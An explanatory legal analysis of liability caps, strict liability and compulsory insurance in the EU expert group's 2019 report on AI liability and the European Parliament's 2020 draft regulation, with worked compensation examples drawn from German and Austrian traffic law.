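# Liability caps in the EU expert group's 2019 report on artificial intelligence, and in the Parliament's 2020 proposal

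## The 2019 report: strict liability for operators and conditional insurance

Civil liability law determines who pays when a machine injures someone. In the European Union most of that law is national. The main exception is the Product Liability Directive of 1985 (Directive 85/374/EEC, which Directive (EU) 2024/2853 has since replaced), which makes producers pay for harm from defective products. From 2017 the EU institutions debated whether artificial intelligence (AI) called for further rules, and two texts from that debate differ on the maximum sum a liable person should have to pay. An independent expert group's report of November 2019 neither recommended nor rejected ceilings, while the regulation that the European Parliament requested in October 2020, which never became law, would have fixed them. The experts' plan for liability had two main parts: payment without proof of fault for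 some technologies, and compulsory insurance under certain conditions.

### The expert group and its standing

The European Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018. One of the group's two formations dealt with the Product Liability Directive. The other, the New Technologies Formation, wrote *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). This formation had 16 members, mostly academics, who met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. They compared national laws and worked through practical cases such as autonomous cars, smart homes, drones and healthcare applications. The report appeared on 21 November 2019, according to the European Parliament's resolution on AI liability (2020).

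The Commission had asked whether existing liability rules suited the new technologies and, if not, what should change. It confined the recommendations to non-contractual liability, meaning duties to pay compensation that exist without a contract, such as a driver's duty to an injured pedestrian. Safety rules and technical standards lay outside the task.

The report does not bind the Commission, and a notice inside the cover attributes the views to the authors alone. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a note from the digital security trade association Eurosmart, reports that Dirk Staudenmayer, who headed the contract law unit in the Commission's justice department, told the Parliament's legal affairs committee the following January that the report was not the Commission's official line. Even so, one of its co-authors wrote in an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute (2022), a British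 research body, that it "served as a basis for further EU activities". The official copy is in the catalogue of the Publications Office of the EU, and Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues reprint the text as an annex to a book on civil liability for AI.

### Fault, strict liability, caps and insurance

A loss generally stays with the person who suffers it, unless there is a convincing reason to shift it. Fault liability shifts it to a person who acted wrongly or carelessly. In an example from the report, a retailer keeps its delivery drones flying through a foreseeable storm, and one falls and badly injures a passer-by. The retailer is at fault and must pay. Strict liability is a duty to pay regardless of fault, so the retailer would owe the passer-by compensation even if the drone had been faultlessly maintained and had fallen on a calm day. Both kinds can apply to the same accident, and the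 experts wanted victims with a strict liability claim to be able to claim for fault as well.

Full compensation covers the victim's whole recoverable loss, so a victim who loses EUR 800,000 receives EUR 800,000. A cap, or ceiling, is the most a liable person must pay, however large the loss. With a cap of EUR 500,000, the same victim would receive EUR 500,000 and would have to bear the other EUR 300,000 or find it elsewhere. Compulsory liability insurance is a legal duty to hold insurance that compensates people for harm the insured is liable for. With motor insurance, for example, a cyclist injured by a careless driver gets paid even if the driver has no money.

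Since the 19th century, European legislatures have applied strict liability to new technologies such as trains, motor vehicles, nuclear power, power lines and pipelines. The law permits these technologies although some risk remains however carefully people use them, and the usual argument is that whoever controls and profits from the activity should bear that risk. Strict liability also helps victims of AI because they need not prove that anybody made a mistake, which can require costly expert analysis when software has changed through updates or its own learning. They must still show that the technology caused the harm.

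### When an operator should pay without fault

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered strict liability appropriate for technologies that may typically cause significant harm and that people operate in non-private environments (Key Finding 9), but not for AI as such, and wrote that novelty alone does not justify it. The finding contains the words "for example", so other technologies may also qualify. Whether harm counts as significant depends on its likely frequency and severity combined. A new technology belongs under strict liability if its possible harm resembles that of risks already covered, such as motor traffic, because victims of similar dangers should be treated similarly.

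In 2019, strict liability would have applied mainly to things that move in public spaces. The experts named vehicles, drones, and delivery or cleaning robots of "a certain minimum weight, moved at a certain minimum speed", but gave no figure for either minimum.

The report's Illustration 6 applies the rule to a robot that carries heavy component parts in a factory. A malfunction in the sensors that control its path sends the robot out of the building, and it runs into a passer-by on the street. Existing motor vehicle rules may not cover such a machine, but the passer-by should still be able to claim from the factory without proving that the company or any of its staff did something wrong.

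Smart-home appliances will typically fall outside the rule. Stationary surgical or industrial robots that work only in a confined place may also fall outside it, because few people come near them and those who do usually have other protection. Patients have a contract, and factory staff have workers' compensation. In another example, a surgical robot malfunctions unforeseeably even though the hospital took every possible care. The experts argued that denying the patient compensation here would be inconsistent, since the hospital would have to answer for comparable misconduct by a human doctor.

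The experts said that strict liability, where it applies, should have the same features as other no-fault liability for comparable risks. Whether to cap it would therefore depend on whether liability for those risks is capped.

### Who counts as the operator

Traditional strict liability for machines usually falls on an owner or keeper. The experts discussed at length whether that still made sense. Human error caused most road accidents in the past, but malfunctioning technology may cause most of them in future, and the producer is in the best position to prevent malfunctions. However, the owner still decides when and where to use the machine, and benefits directly from it. Making the producer strictly liable for operation would also change less than it seems, because owners would pay for the producer's insurance through the machine's price.

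Key Finding 10 of the 2019 report places strict liability on the operator, a flexible term for the person who controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from running it. Control can range from switching a device on to determining what it does. As systems become more autonomous, whoever shapes the algorithms through continuous updates may have more influence than whoever switches the device on.

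One technology can have two operators, as in Illustration 7's example of a privately owned self-driving car. The owner decides whether to take the car shopping or on a business trip, and how often, and so is the frontend operator, the one who mainly decides on the use of the technology. The producer or another company is the backend operator, the one who continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. It supplies cloud navigation, updates the maps and driving software, and decides when the car needs maintenance. If a mobility service's fleet company also runs the software, it is both the frontend and the backend operator.

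If there are two operators, Key Finding 11 puts strict liability on the one with more control over the risks. The experts based this test on control rather than benefit because benefit is often very hard to quantify. The frontend operator will very often have more control, but if a car is heavily backend-driven, the software provider may have more, even though a private individual owns the car.

The experts acknowledged that such a test would invite dispute if it were left to the courts case by case. They wrote that the legislature should ideally specify in advance which operator is liable. For cars at automation levels 4 and 5, the two highest on the usual scale, it could choose the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register. That provider would take out the insurance and pass the premiums on through its fees. An operator who has paid a victim could then recover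 money from others who contributed to the risk, such as the producer of a defective car.

### Insurance only where the risk calls for it

The report proposes compulsory insurance only under certain conditions, but summaries often describe it as proposing compulsory insurance across the board. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, the most detailed critique of the report discussed here, write that the group "suggests the imposition of compulsory insurance duties", although their introduction uses the more accurate word "possibly".

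According to Key Finding 33, the more frequent or severe the potential harm, and the less likely the operator is to be able to pay victims individually, the more suitable compulsory insurance "may be". In the explanation that follows, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies warned against attaching the duty automatically to an activity and called for a careful analysis of whether it is needed. Some operators can pay for the losses they are likely to cause out of their own funds. For other risks, insurance may be unavailable because insurers traditionally estimate risk from past claims, and a new technology has few or none. If no insurance is available, a law that requires proof of insurance before anyone may use the technology effectively bans it.

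The experts mentioned a cap on liability as a partial remedy for this, along with a looser duty that would let operators provide other financial security instead of insurance. They still thought compulsory insurance advisable for certain technologies, above all where the risks are highly significant and operators could probably not compensate every victim. The sectors they considered most suitable included transport, hazardous activities, and industries with a high potential for personal injury or environmental damage. They cited motor insurance as evidence that such a duty can work well, and suggested letting victims claim directly from the insurer for risks like those of road traffic. Catastrophic losses might still exceed what private insurers can cover, and for these the experts pointed to the public-private arrangement for nuclear power plants in the United States.

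The European Parliament went further in 2020 and asked for compulsory insurance for every AI system on its high-risk list.

Compensation funds, which pay victims from a common pool, have a smaller role. Under Key Finding 34, they may protect people who are entitled to compensation but whose claims cannot be satisfied. The experts saw no need for new funds as long as the liability rules work properly. But where insurance is compulsory, they recommended adding a fund for harm caused by unidentified or uninsured technology, modelled on the one in the EU's Motor Insurance Directive. They also raised the possibility of a scheme for people seriously injured by cyberattacks, who often cannot identify the hacker, equivalent to existing compensation for victims of violent crime.

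### Objections to the risk line and the insurance plan

Bertolini and Episcopo mainly criticize the division between high-risk technologies and others. The experts never specified how severe or frequent harm must be for a technology to count as high-risk, so Bertolini and Episcopo consider the definition circular. An operator could not tell beforehand which standard applied. A doctor who uses diagnostic software, for instance, might find out only from a judge, after a patient had been harmed. Reliable risk data often do not exist, and past data are a poor guide to systems that keep changing after sale.

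The test would indeed be too vague as a rule for courts, but the experts were mostly advising lawmakers, who could turn it into a list of named technologies. Bertolini and Episcopo anticipate this answer and reply that a list would make the definition superfluous. That goes a little far, since lawmakers still need a reason to list one machine and not another. Comparison with risks already under strict liability gives them one, though it does not tell them where the list should end.

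The examples are easier to criticise. A smart-home device can start a house fire that kills guests who never accepted the risk, yet the report leaves it outside strict liability because the harm happens in private. The victims would have a claim against the producer, who would have to disprove a defect if proving one were disproportionately difficult or costly. They would still be worse off than the passer-by in Illustration 6, who need not argue about defects at all. Bertolini and Episcopo also object that the experts' emphasis on physical movement neglects software with no physical form, such as diagnostic programs and automated trading. This objection is stronger for diagnostic software than for trading, because strict liability typically does not cover purely financial harm.

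They also question why small losses should require proof of fault. A victim with a minor claim has the least reason to pay for a lawsuit, and if many of these victims give up, the operator avoids a cost that may be large in total. They prefer separate rules for each class of application, as the EU already had for drones, with strict liability on one clearly identified party.

Bertolini has since moved closer to the experts' structure. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini 2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems. It still insists on a single defendant, the operator who controls the system and benefits economically from it. By then the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, had defined "high-risk" in law, which removes much of the uncertainty criticised in the 2021 article.

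Bertolini and Episcopo warn that compulsory insurance may fail where risks are too high or too hard to calculate, or where there are too few users to share them. The experts had raised much the same difficulty, citing a lack of experience. But Bertolini and Episcopo would rely far more on no-fault compensation funds, financed by taxes or public subsidies if necessary and possibly combined with liability caps proportionate to the potential harm. The experts' wording on funds is broad enough to cover victims of an insolvent operator who could not find an insurer. However, their explanation recommends a general fund only where insurance is already compulsory, which leaves those victims with no clear source of payment.

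## What the report said about caps and full compensation

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies discussed caps in six places: on pages 26–27, 38, 39, 40 and 61, and in a footnote on page 62. Only page 40 contains a recommendation, which is about how a legislature should decide whether to have a cap. The experts gave no figure for a cap, and the word does not appear in the executive summary or the 34 key findings.

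### Caps in existing law

The experts wrote on pages 26–27 that legislatures often combine strict liability with caps or other restrictions, to offset the greater liability risk for those who benefit from the technology. They added that caps are also commonly justified as helping to make a risk insurable, since strict liability statutes often require insurance. The experts reported both justifications without endorsing either.

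The expert group then considered whether strict liability discourages research. It wrote that strict liability may make some people hesitate, but that uncertainty about liability is an even stronger deterrent. A specific statute, in its view, defines the risk and helps to make it insurable. This argument also applies to a statute without a cap, which would settle who has to pay and leave open only how large the largest claim could be.

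On page 39, which is also descriptive, the experts noted that strict liability regimes differ considerably even within one country, and gave the choice for or against caps as an example.

The footnote on page 62 concerns a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics. One of the resolution's suggestions was a compensation fund whose contributors would have limited liability in return. The experts noted that academics had made similar proposals but did not adopt the idea themselves.

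### Robots as legal persons, and risks without insurance

On page 38, the experts describe a cap as a drawback of giving robots a legal status of their own. The Parliament's 2017 resolution had asked the Commission to consider such a status, possibly as "electronic persons". A company, for example, is a legal person, which means it can own property and people can sue it. The experts saw no need to treat machines this way. They wrote that an electronic person could pay victims only from funds that somebody had assigned to it, and that this "would amount to putting a cap on liability".

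In Illustration 5, the experts consider a fully autonomous car that is itself liable for accidents. Victims would receive money only if someone insured the car or gave it assets. If those assets were too small, victims would have a strong incentive to pursue whoever benefits from the car. If the assets were large enough to pay what victims receive today, making the car a legal person would be a formality. Because creditors of an underfunded company try to reach the people behind it, the experts expected similar attempts at "piercing the electronic veil".

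Only part of this argument applies to statutory caps. Whoever funds an electronic person could choose a very low sum, whereas a legislature sets a statutory cap publicly and can raise it. But any cap gives a badly injured victim a reason to look for another defendant or legal ground.

The passage most favourable to caps is on page 61, where the experts suggested a cap as a partial remedy for missing insurance cover. The law would fix the amount in advance and adjust it regularly.

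The expert group did not explain why a cap would be only a partial remedy. One possible reason is that a cap limits the size of each claim but does not help an insurer predict how many claims there will be, which is also hard to know when a technology is new. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 delivery robots and the cap is EUR 1 million per accident. If the insurer does not know whether to expect one serious accident a year or 20, its worst case could be EUR 1 million or EUR 20 million a year.

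Regular adjustment matters because inflation reduces what a fixed sum can buy. At 2 percent annual inflation, EUR 1 million will buy in 20 years what about EUR 670,000 buys today.

### The argument from comparable risks

The recommendation on page 40 applies Key Finding 5. Under that finding, similar liability regimes should govern comparable risks, and this should also determine "which losses are recoverable to what extent". The reasoning runs as follows:

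1. The law should treat victims alike if similar dangers harm them.
2. Some new technologies create dangers similar to those already under strict liability, such as motor traffic.
3. The existing rules for those dangers already settle whether a cap applies.

A legislature that extends strict liability to a new technology should therefore follow the closest existing regime on caps. The experts wanted it to do the same when deciding whether victims can be compensated for non-financial losses, such as pain.

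The principle of equal treatment is hard to dispute, since a pedestrian with a broken spine has the same needs whether a van or a delivery robot hit her. It is difficult to apply because existing liability regimes differ on how much compensation a victim can receive.

German and Austrian traffic law cap liability differently. Germany limits the total for all the victims of one accident. Austria does too, but it also limits each injured person to EUR 2.13 million as a lump sum or EUR 140,000 a year, according to JUSLINE's *§ 15 EKHG Haftungshöchstbeträge*, an Austrian legal database's copy of the statute as it stood in January 2022. A pedestrian who was the only victim and lost EUR 4 million could recover all of it under Germany's EUR 5 million limit for ordinary cars. In Austria, her strict liability claim would be capped at EUR 2.13 million if she took a lump sum.

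In Key Finding 5, the experts add that existing differences between regimes for comparable risks "should ideally be eliminated", but they do not say how. Countries could remove the differences by abolishing all caps, adopting the highest one or agreeing on an average.

The argument works better if each country applies it to its own law. The experts seem to have intended this, since they wrote that most member states could largely carry out their plan by simply extending existing strict liability schemes. Germany would then extend its current maximums to robots, and a country without a cap would have none for robots either. But a single regulation for the whole EU, such as the one the Parliament requested in 2020, needs one rule on caps, and none follows from the argument.

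Some technologies also have no close match among those already covered by strict liability. The experts noted that strict liability for operating software is largely unknown in Europe, apart from narrow exceptions such as certain state-run databases. A legislature therefore has no obvious existing cap to copy for a diagnostic program.

Even for a robot on wheels, it can be hard to identify the closest existing liability rule. The German Road Traffic Act generally exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h on level ground from strict liability, but not vehicles with an autonomous driving function while they drive autonomously. A slow delivery robot that meets the statutory definition would therefore come under strict liability with a cap. For a similar robot outside the definition, the closest rule would not impose strict liability, so there would be no cap to copy.

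Research since 2019 has started from a similar uncertainty. The publisher's description of *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Software* (Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues, 2023) calls it a "largely unresolved question" how existing tort law (the law on compensation for wrongs outside contract) allocates harm from AI. The book's opening study, *Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Geistfeld, Karner and Koch, 2023), examined that question through three use cases. Ernst Karner and Bernhard Koch, who wrote the part on Europe, had both been members of the expert group.

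### The same car with and without a cap

German traffic law shows how a cap affects individual victims. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is strictly liable for death, injury and property damage that the vehicle causes in operation. The only exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, which does not normally include a fault in the car's automation.

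Section 12 limits liability for one accident to EUR 5 million for death and injury and EUR 1 million for property damage, according to the May 2026 text on the German justice ministry's online service. These limits double to EUR 10 million and EUR 2 million if an automated or autonomous driving function causes the harm. Compensation for future losses, such as lost earnings and lifelong care, normally takes the form of regular payments, whose capital value counts towards the limit.

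If total claims exceed the cap, the Act reduces every victim's payment by the same proportion so that the total stays within it.

Suppose a self-driving car's sensors fail although everyone involved took proper care, and the car hits three pedestrians and a shop. The pedestrians' recoverable losses are EUR 6 million, EUR 4 million and EUR 2.5 million, or EUR 12.5 million in total. The German limit of EUR 10 million is 80 percent of that total, so each pedestrian receives 80 percent of their loss. The shop owner's loss of EUR 1.5 million falls under the separate property limit. The table compares this result with an accident in which a person was driving and no one was at fault, and with a country that has the same strict liability but no cap.

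| Victim's loss (EUR million) | Germany, car driving itself | Germany, person driving | Country without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pedestrian: 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Second pedestrian: 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Third pedestrian: 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Shop owner: 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| **Total: 14.0** | **11.5** | **6.0** | **14.0** |

These limits would make no difference in most accidents, because the losses are far smaller. They matter when one accident injures many people or a young victim needs care for life.

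If a self-driving car and an ordinary car posed the same risk, the argument from comparable risks would require the same cap for both. The two German columns show that Germany doubled the cap for self-driving cars. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, the higher maximums compensate for an increased risk. That fits the experts' principle if automation does increase the risk. But many people expect self-driving cars to be safer, and the experts observed that non-human helpers are safer than people in many areas of application. Germany has little experience from which to tell whether the risk is higher. On 27 April 2026, no vehicle in the country had an operating permit for automation level 4, at which a car can drive without human supervision in certain conditions.

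The Act also caps liability for harm caused by dangerous goods, at EUR 10 million for injuries and another EUR 10 million for damage to land and buildings. It sets no cap for armoured tracked vehicles. The Act generally allows victims more money when the danger is greater, as the experts' principle would suggest, but the legislature still had to choose the amounts.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages conclude that keeping the keeper's liability protects accident victims without gaps. This is right in that victims always have someone to claim from, except in cases of force majeure. The conclusion is less convincing on the amount, since the first pedestrian in the example is still EUR 1.2 million short.

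### When a fault claim goes beyond the cap

A victim may be able to recover more than a cap on strict liability allows, because the experts kept the parallel claim for fault (p. 40). In Illustration 9, where a delivery drone is flown in a storm, the injured passer-by may have both claims against the retailer.

Suppose her loss is EUR 800,000 and strict liability is capped at EUR 500,000. She could claim the other EUR 300,000 by proving that the retailer was careless, provided national law does not cap the fault claim. She could not collect the same loss twice. If the drone had been well maintained and had fallen on a calm day, she would have no fault claim and could recover only EUR 500,000, unless a defect gave her a claim against the producer.

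The cap therefore affects most the victims for whom strict liability exists, those harmed by an accident that was nobody's fault.

Existing law limits some fault claims, and the experts did not say otherwise. In Illustration 10, an airline fails to learn about a new autopilot feature that can crash the plane. The experts said the airline might be liable for fault, but that international agreements may limit what it owes. They also noted that contractual liability is usually limited by the contract and sometimes by statute. This slightly weakens their case for leaving surgical robots outside strict liability, which relied partly on the patient's contract with the hospital.

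German law has both capped and uncapped fault claims. Under section 18 of the Road Traffic Act, a driver is liable unless they prove they were not at fault, but the caps in section 12 apply. Section 16 allows wider liability under other federal laws. The most important of these is the Civil Code's general fault rule. The section 12 caps do not apply to it, but the victim normally has to prove fault.

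The keeper of a driverless car must maintain it and check it every day before it sets off. If the keeper skipped the check and this caused the crash, the three pedestrians could claim the missing EUR 2.5 million from the keeper under the Civil Code. They might also have a claim against the technical supervisor, if careless, who monitors the car from outside and must switch it off in an emergency. Either claim is worth only as much as the defendant or an insurer can pay.

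Several of the experts' other proposals would make it easier for victims to recover more than a cap allows. Under Key Finding 27, the operator would have to disprove fault if proving it were disproportionately difficult or costly for the victim. Under Key Finding 24, the operator could also have to disprove fault after breaking a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The experts also observed that courts in many countries have raised the duty of care so far that fault liability is hard to tell apart from strict liability.

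The report did not connect these points with caps, but they pose a problem for the insurance argument on page 61. The easier it is to win a fault claim above the cap, the less an insurer can use the cap to estimate the largest possible payment. The insurer would have to rely on a limit in the policy itself, and the operator would bear any amount above that limit.

### How far the experts supported full compensation

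The experts worried repeatedly that victims would receive too little. At the start of their recommendations, they called it "questionable" whether existing law could fully compensate harm from the new technologies. Key Finding 3(b) describes the problem as unequal treatment, since victims of a new technology may receive no compensation, or less than people harmed in an equivalent situation by a human or an older machine.

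The experts mostly discussed cases where victims face obstacles to winning a claim. In Illustration 20, a smart alarm fails during a burglary. Three companies supplied connected parts of the system, and the homeowner cannot show which part caused the failure. The experts warned of "serious undercompensation" compared with when one identifiable manufacturer made the whole alarm. They proposed letting the homeowner claim the full loss from any of the three companies, because the companies had cooperated in supplying a single system.

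That remedy does favour full payment. Some legal systems and reform proposals would instead make each possible wrongdoer pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. If the burglary cost EUR 90,000 and the three companies were equally likely to be responsible, each would owe EUR 30,000, and the homeowner would lose a third of her compensation if one were insolvent. Under the experts' rule, she could collect all EUR 90,000 from a solvent company, which could then seek contributions from the others.

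However, no key finding guarantees full compensation. The experts' minimum was "basic protection" of important interests such as life, health and property. Beyond that, they asked for victims to be treated the same as victims in comparable cases, which means full compensation only if victims in those cases receive it.

Even without caps, victims might not recover everything they lose, because national law first decides which losses count. In the report's Illustration 24, a hacker deletes a customer's photos from badly secured cloud storage. The provider would owe the cost of restoring the files, but whether it would also owe something for the lost family memories depends on the country.

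Product liability also had a limit at the lower end. The 1985 directive set a threshold of 500 ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for property damage, and countries disagreed on how to apply it. For a loss of 1,200 ECU, some allowed the whole amount because it exceeded the threshold, while others subtracted the threshold and allowed 700 ECU.

Key Finding 3(b) is therefore compatible with caps, but it gives legislatures a reason not to set them lower for AI than for comparable conventional technology. A country that caps strict liability for ordinary cars could apply the same cap to self-driving ones, but a country with no such cap would create the inequality that the experts wanted to remove if it capped liability only for self-driving cars. The EUR 2 million ceiling that the Parliament proposed in 2020 for death and injury is less than half the maximum under German law for an accident with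 an ordinary car.

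## The Parliament's fixed ceilings of 2020

The 2020 text was a request from the European Parliament, which cannot propose EU laws itself, for the Commission to propose one. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows such requests, and the Commission may decline them if it gives reasons. Members adopted the text on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary of the procedure. It included a complete draft regulation of 15 articles, with exact amounts for the liability caps.

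The draft regulation divides AI systems into two groups. Operators of listed high-risk systems are strictly liable, up to fixed ceilings. Operators of all other systems are liable for fault, and national law determines how much they owe.

### Strict liability and insurance for listed systems

Article 4 makes the operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable for the harm the system causes, even if the system acted autonomously. The only exceptions are force majeure and cases where the victim was solely to blame.

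Article 4 would apply to the systems listed in an annex to the regulation. The Commission would review the list at least every six months and could change it by a delegated act, a procedure in which the Parliament and the member states' governments can object but do not negotiate a new law.

The Parliament left this list empty, so it fixed the ceilings without settling which systems they would apply to. In May 2020 Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat who drafted the text as rapporteur, had named five kinds of system: drones, vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous devices that clean public places. *Regulating high-risk AI*, a note by the law firm CMS, points out that the final version does not contain his list.

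Every operator of a listed system would need liability insurance. The frontend operator would insure the running of the system, and the backend operator would insure its own services. The cover would have to be "adequate in relation to the amounts and extent of compensation" in Articles 5 and 6, so the ceilings would also determine how much insurance an operator had to buy. Existing motor insurance, for example, would be enough if it covered those amounts.

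### The amounts in Article 5

Article 5 sets two maximums for listed systems:

- EUR 2 million for death or for harm to a person's health or physical integrity
- EUR 1 million for damage to property, or for significant immaterial harm that results in a verifiable economic loss

Immaterial harm is harm to something other than a person's body or belongings. Under recital 16 (a paragraph of the regulation's preamble), it is significant if the victim suffers considerable detriment, a demonstrable impairment of personal interests and an economic loss. Distress alone would not meet this test, but a consultant who loses clients because an AI system wrongly labels her a fraudster might qualify.

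If one operation of a system harms several people and their combined compensation exceeds the maximum, Article 5(2) reduces each payment by the same proportion.

### How EUR 10 million became EUR 2 million

Voss (2020), in *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime*, initially proposed higher ceilings of EUR 10 million for death and injury and EUR 2 million for property damage. Each ceiling was a total for everyone harmed by one operation of one system, and the same pro rata rule applied when claims exceeded it.

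The amendments that match the adopted figures came from Javier Nart, a Spanish member. *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)*, on Parltrack, a website that republishes parliamentary records, shows that he asked to cut the EUR 10 million ceiling to EUR 2 million and the EUR 2 million ceiling to EUR 1 million. He also wanted the preamble to say that the ceiling concerned "the damage of a single person". Parltrack lists another amendment from him to the pro rata rule but shows no text for it, probably because he wanted to delete the rule. If so, he was asking for a lower ceiling that would apply to each victim separately.

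Parltrack gives no reason for his cuts. Renew Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the liberal group's statement on the committee vote of 1 October, does not explain the figures either. In it, the group's negotiator, Liesje Schreinemacher, spoke of balancing consumers' rights to compensation with the EU's competitive position but did not mention the ceilings.

Negotiators for four other political groups wanted something different:

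- Evelyne Gebhardt, for the Socialists and Democrats, asked to delete the ceilings and the pro rata rule and require full compensation, as Parltrack records. She also wanted a fund for cases without insurance cover.
- Sergey Lagodinsky, for the Greens, also asked to delete the ceilings. According to Parltrack, he wanted national rules on damages to decide the amounts.
- Kosma Złotowski, for the European Conservatives and Reformists, wanted "not less than" EUR 10 million and EUR 2 million, according to Parltrack's *23 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2020/2014(INL)*. Taken literally, this would award EUR 10 million for a broken finger. He presumably meant that no cap could be lower.
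- Emmanuel Maurel, for the Left, kept Voss's figures but extended them to mental harm and "moral prejudice", as Parltrack's *Activities of Emmanuel MAUREL related to 2020/2014(INL)* shows. Another of his amendments described the regime as one that "guarantees full compensation", which a ceiling cannot do.

None of the four asked for lower ceilings. Only 65 members voted against the final resolution or abstained, and the Socialists alone had more than 140 seats, so most Socialists must have voted for a text with ceilings that their negotiator had tried to delete. Their votes are weak evidence of their view of the ceilings, because the vote was on the resolution as a whole.

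### One ceiling per person or per event

The adopted Article 5 is ambiguous, apparently because it combines Nart's figures with Voss's pro rata rule. Article 5(1) allows up to EUR 2 million for the death or injury of "an affected person", which suggests a separate ceiling for each victim. Recital 16 supports this reading, since it says the regulation refers only to "the harm or damage of a single person resulting from a single operation".

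Article 5(2) suggests a single ceiling for the whole event. When the same operation harms several people, the article reduces their payments so that the total is within the amounts in Article 5(1). If each victim had a separate ceiling, this rule would have almost no use. A court might still apply it to a dead victim's dependants, who would then share one maximum. But Article 5(2) covers people who "suffer harm or damage", and the regulation's definition of those words does not fit the loss of a breadwinner's support very well.

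The per-event reading is legally stronger. A recital cannot override an article, and courts avoid interpretations that leave a rule without a purpose. Recital 22 also fits this reading better, because it discusses events with "collective damages" in which compensation far exceeds the maximum. However, the per-person reading is probably closer to what Nart wanted. The Parliament's own summary also gives the impression that the cap is per person, because it repeats "an affected person" and leaves out the pro rata rule.

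Suppose a listed system injures five people in one operation, and each has a recoverable loss of EUR 1.5 million, or EUR 7.5 million in total. Under the May 2020 draft, all five would recover their full losses, because the total is below the EUR 10 million ceiling. If the adopted text's EUR 2 million ceiling applies per event, each victim receives EUR 400,000, about 27 percent of the loss. If it applies per person, all five recover in full.

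The table includes two other accidents, one in which a single victim loses EUR 3 million and another in which 20 people lose EUR 1 million each.

| Accident | Loss per victim (EUR) | May 2020 draft | Adopted text, ceiling per event | Adopted text, ceiling per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 victims | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 400,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 1 victim | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
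| 20 victims | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The single victim, who could be a young person needing care for life, loses EUR 1 million however a court reads the ceiling. If the ceiling is per person, the 20 victims would receive more under the adopted text than under the May draft, which limits the total. Nart's change therefore reduced compensation for the most seriously injured, but could increase it in accidents with many victims if the ceiling is per person.

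The ambiguity also affects how much insurance an operator would need. With a per-event ceiling, an operator would need EUR 2 million of cover for injuries in any one accident. With a per-person ceiling, the amount would depend on how many people the system could injure at once, and Article 4 gives no method for estimating that number.

### Losses that Article 6 does not list

Article 6 lists the losses that count towards the ceilings. An injured person can claim medical costs, lost earnings and the cost of increased needs, such as a carer. If the victim dies, the operator must cover the same losses up to the death, plus funeral costs. The operator must also pay maintenance to anyone the victim was legally required to support, including a child not yet born at the time of the accident.

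The list in Article 6 does not include pain and suffering or the grief of relatives. The heading of "significant immaterial harm" does not cover them either, because it requires an economic loss. If a pedestrian has EUR 100,000 in medical costs and EUR 300,000 in lost earnings, and national law would award another EUR 150,000 for pain, Article 6 provides for EUR 400,000. The shortfall comes from the list and not from the cap, since her whole claim is far below the ceiling. She could argue that the list is open, because compensation for injury "shall include" the named items. The rule for fatal accidents has tighter wording, which leaves less room for this argument.

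Article 6(2) also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It limits compensation for injury to the amount in Article 5(1)(b), the EUR 1 million ceiling for property and immaterial harm, although Article 5(1)(a) allows EUR 2 million for injury. Read literally, Article 6(2) would halve the payment to the victim who lost EUR 3 million. The May draft had the same cross-reference.

### When a less dangerous system leads to a higher payment

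For systems that are not on the list, Article 8 presumes that the operator was at fault. The operator can rebut this by proving that the system was activated without the operator's knowledge, despite all reasonable and necessary measures to prevent it. The operator can also rebut it by proving due diligence, which means choosing a suitable system, putting it into operation properly, monitoring it and installing all available updates.

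Article 9 leaves the amount and extent of compensation for harm caused by unlisted systems to the law of the country where the harm occurred. Suppose a company fails to update an unlisted robot, which then injures a pedestrian and causes her a loss of EUR 3 million. In a country without a cap, she can recover all of it, plus any compensation for pain that national law provides. If a listed system had caused the same injury, she could claim only EUR 2 million under the regulation, even though systems are listed because they are more dangerous.

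Her claim against the operator of the listed system would be easier to win. If the company with the unlisted robot had done everything Article 8 requires, she would receive nothing from it under the regulation. The ceilings could therefore be seen as something victims accept in exchange for certain payment. But a victim with very large losses and a careless operator would recover less under strict liability than under ordinary fault liability, unless she could claim under both.

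### Fault claims and national law above the ceiling

The 2020 text is unclear on whether she could use both. Article 2(3) preserves additional claims against the operator that arise from contract or from rules on product liability, consumer protection, anti-discrimination, labour and environmental protection, but it does not list general fault liability. The May draft had preserved only contractual claims. The longer list matches an amendment by Lagodinsky almost word for word.

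If the list is exhaustive, the passer-by hit by the retailer's drone in the storm could claim at most EUR 2 million from the retailer, however careless it had been. Recital 24 supports this reading because it calls for full harmonisation of liability for AI systems, but Recital 5 counts against it because it says victims need a right to "full compensation". Article 9 does not help her, as it refers to national amounts only for unlisted systems. She could still sue someone other than the operator, such as the producer of a defective drone.

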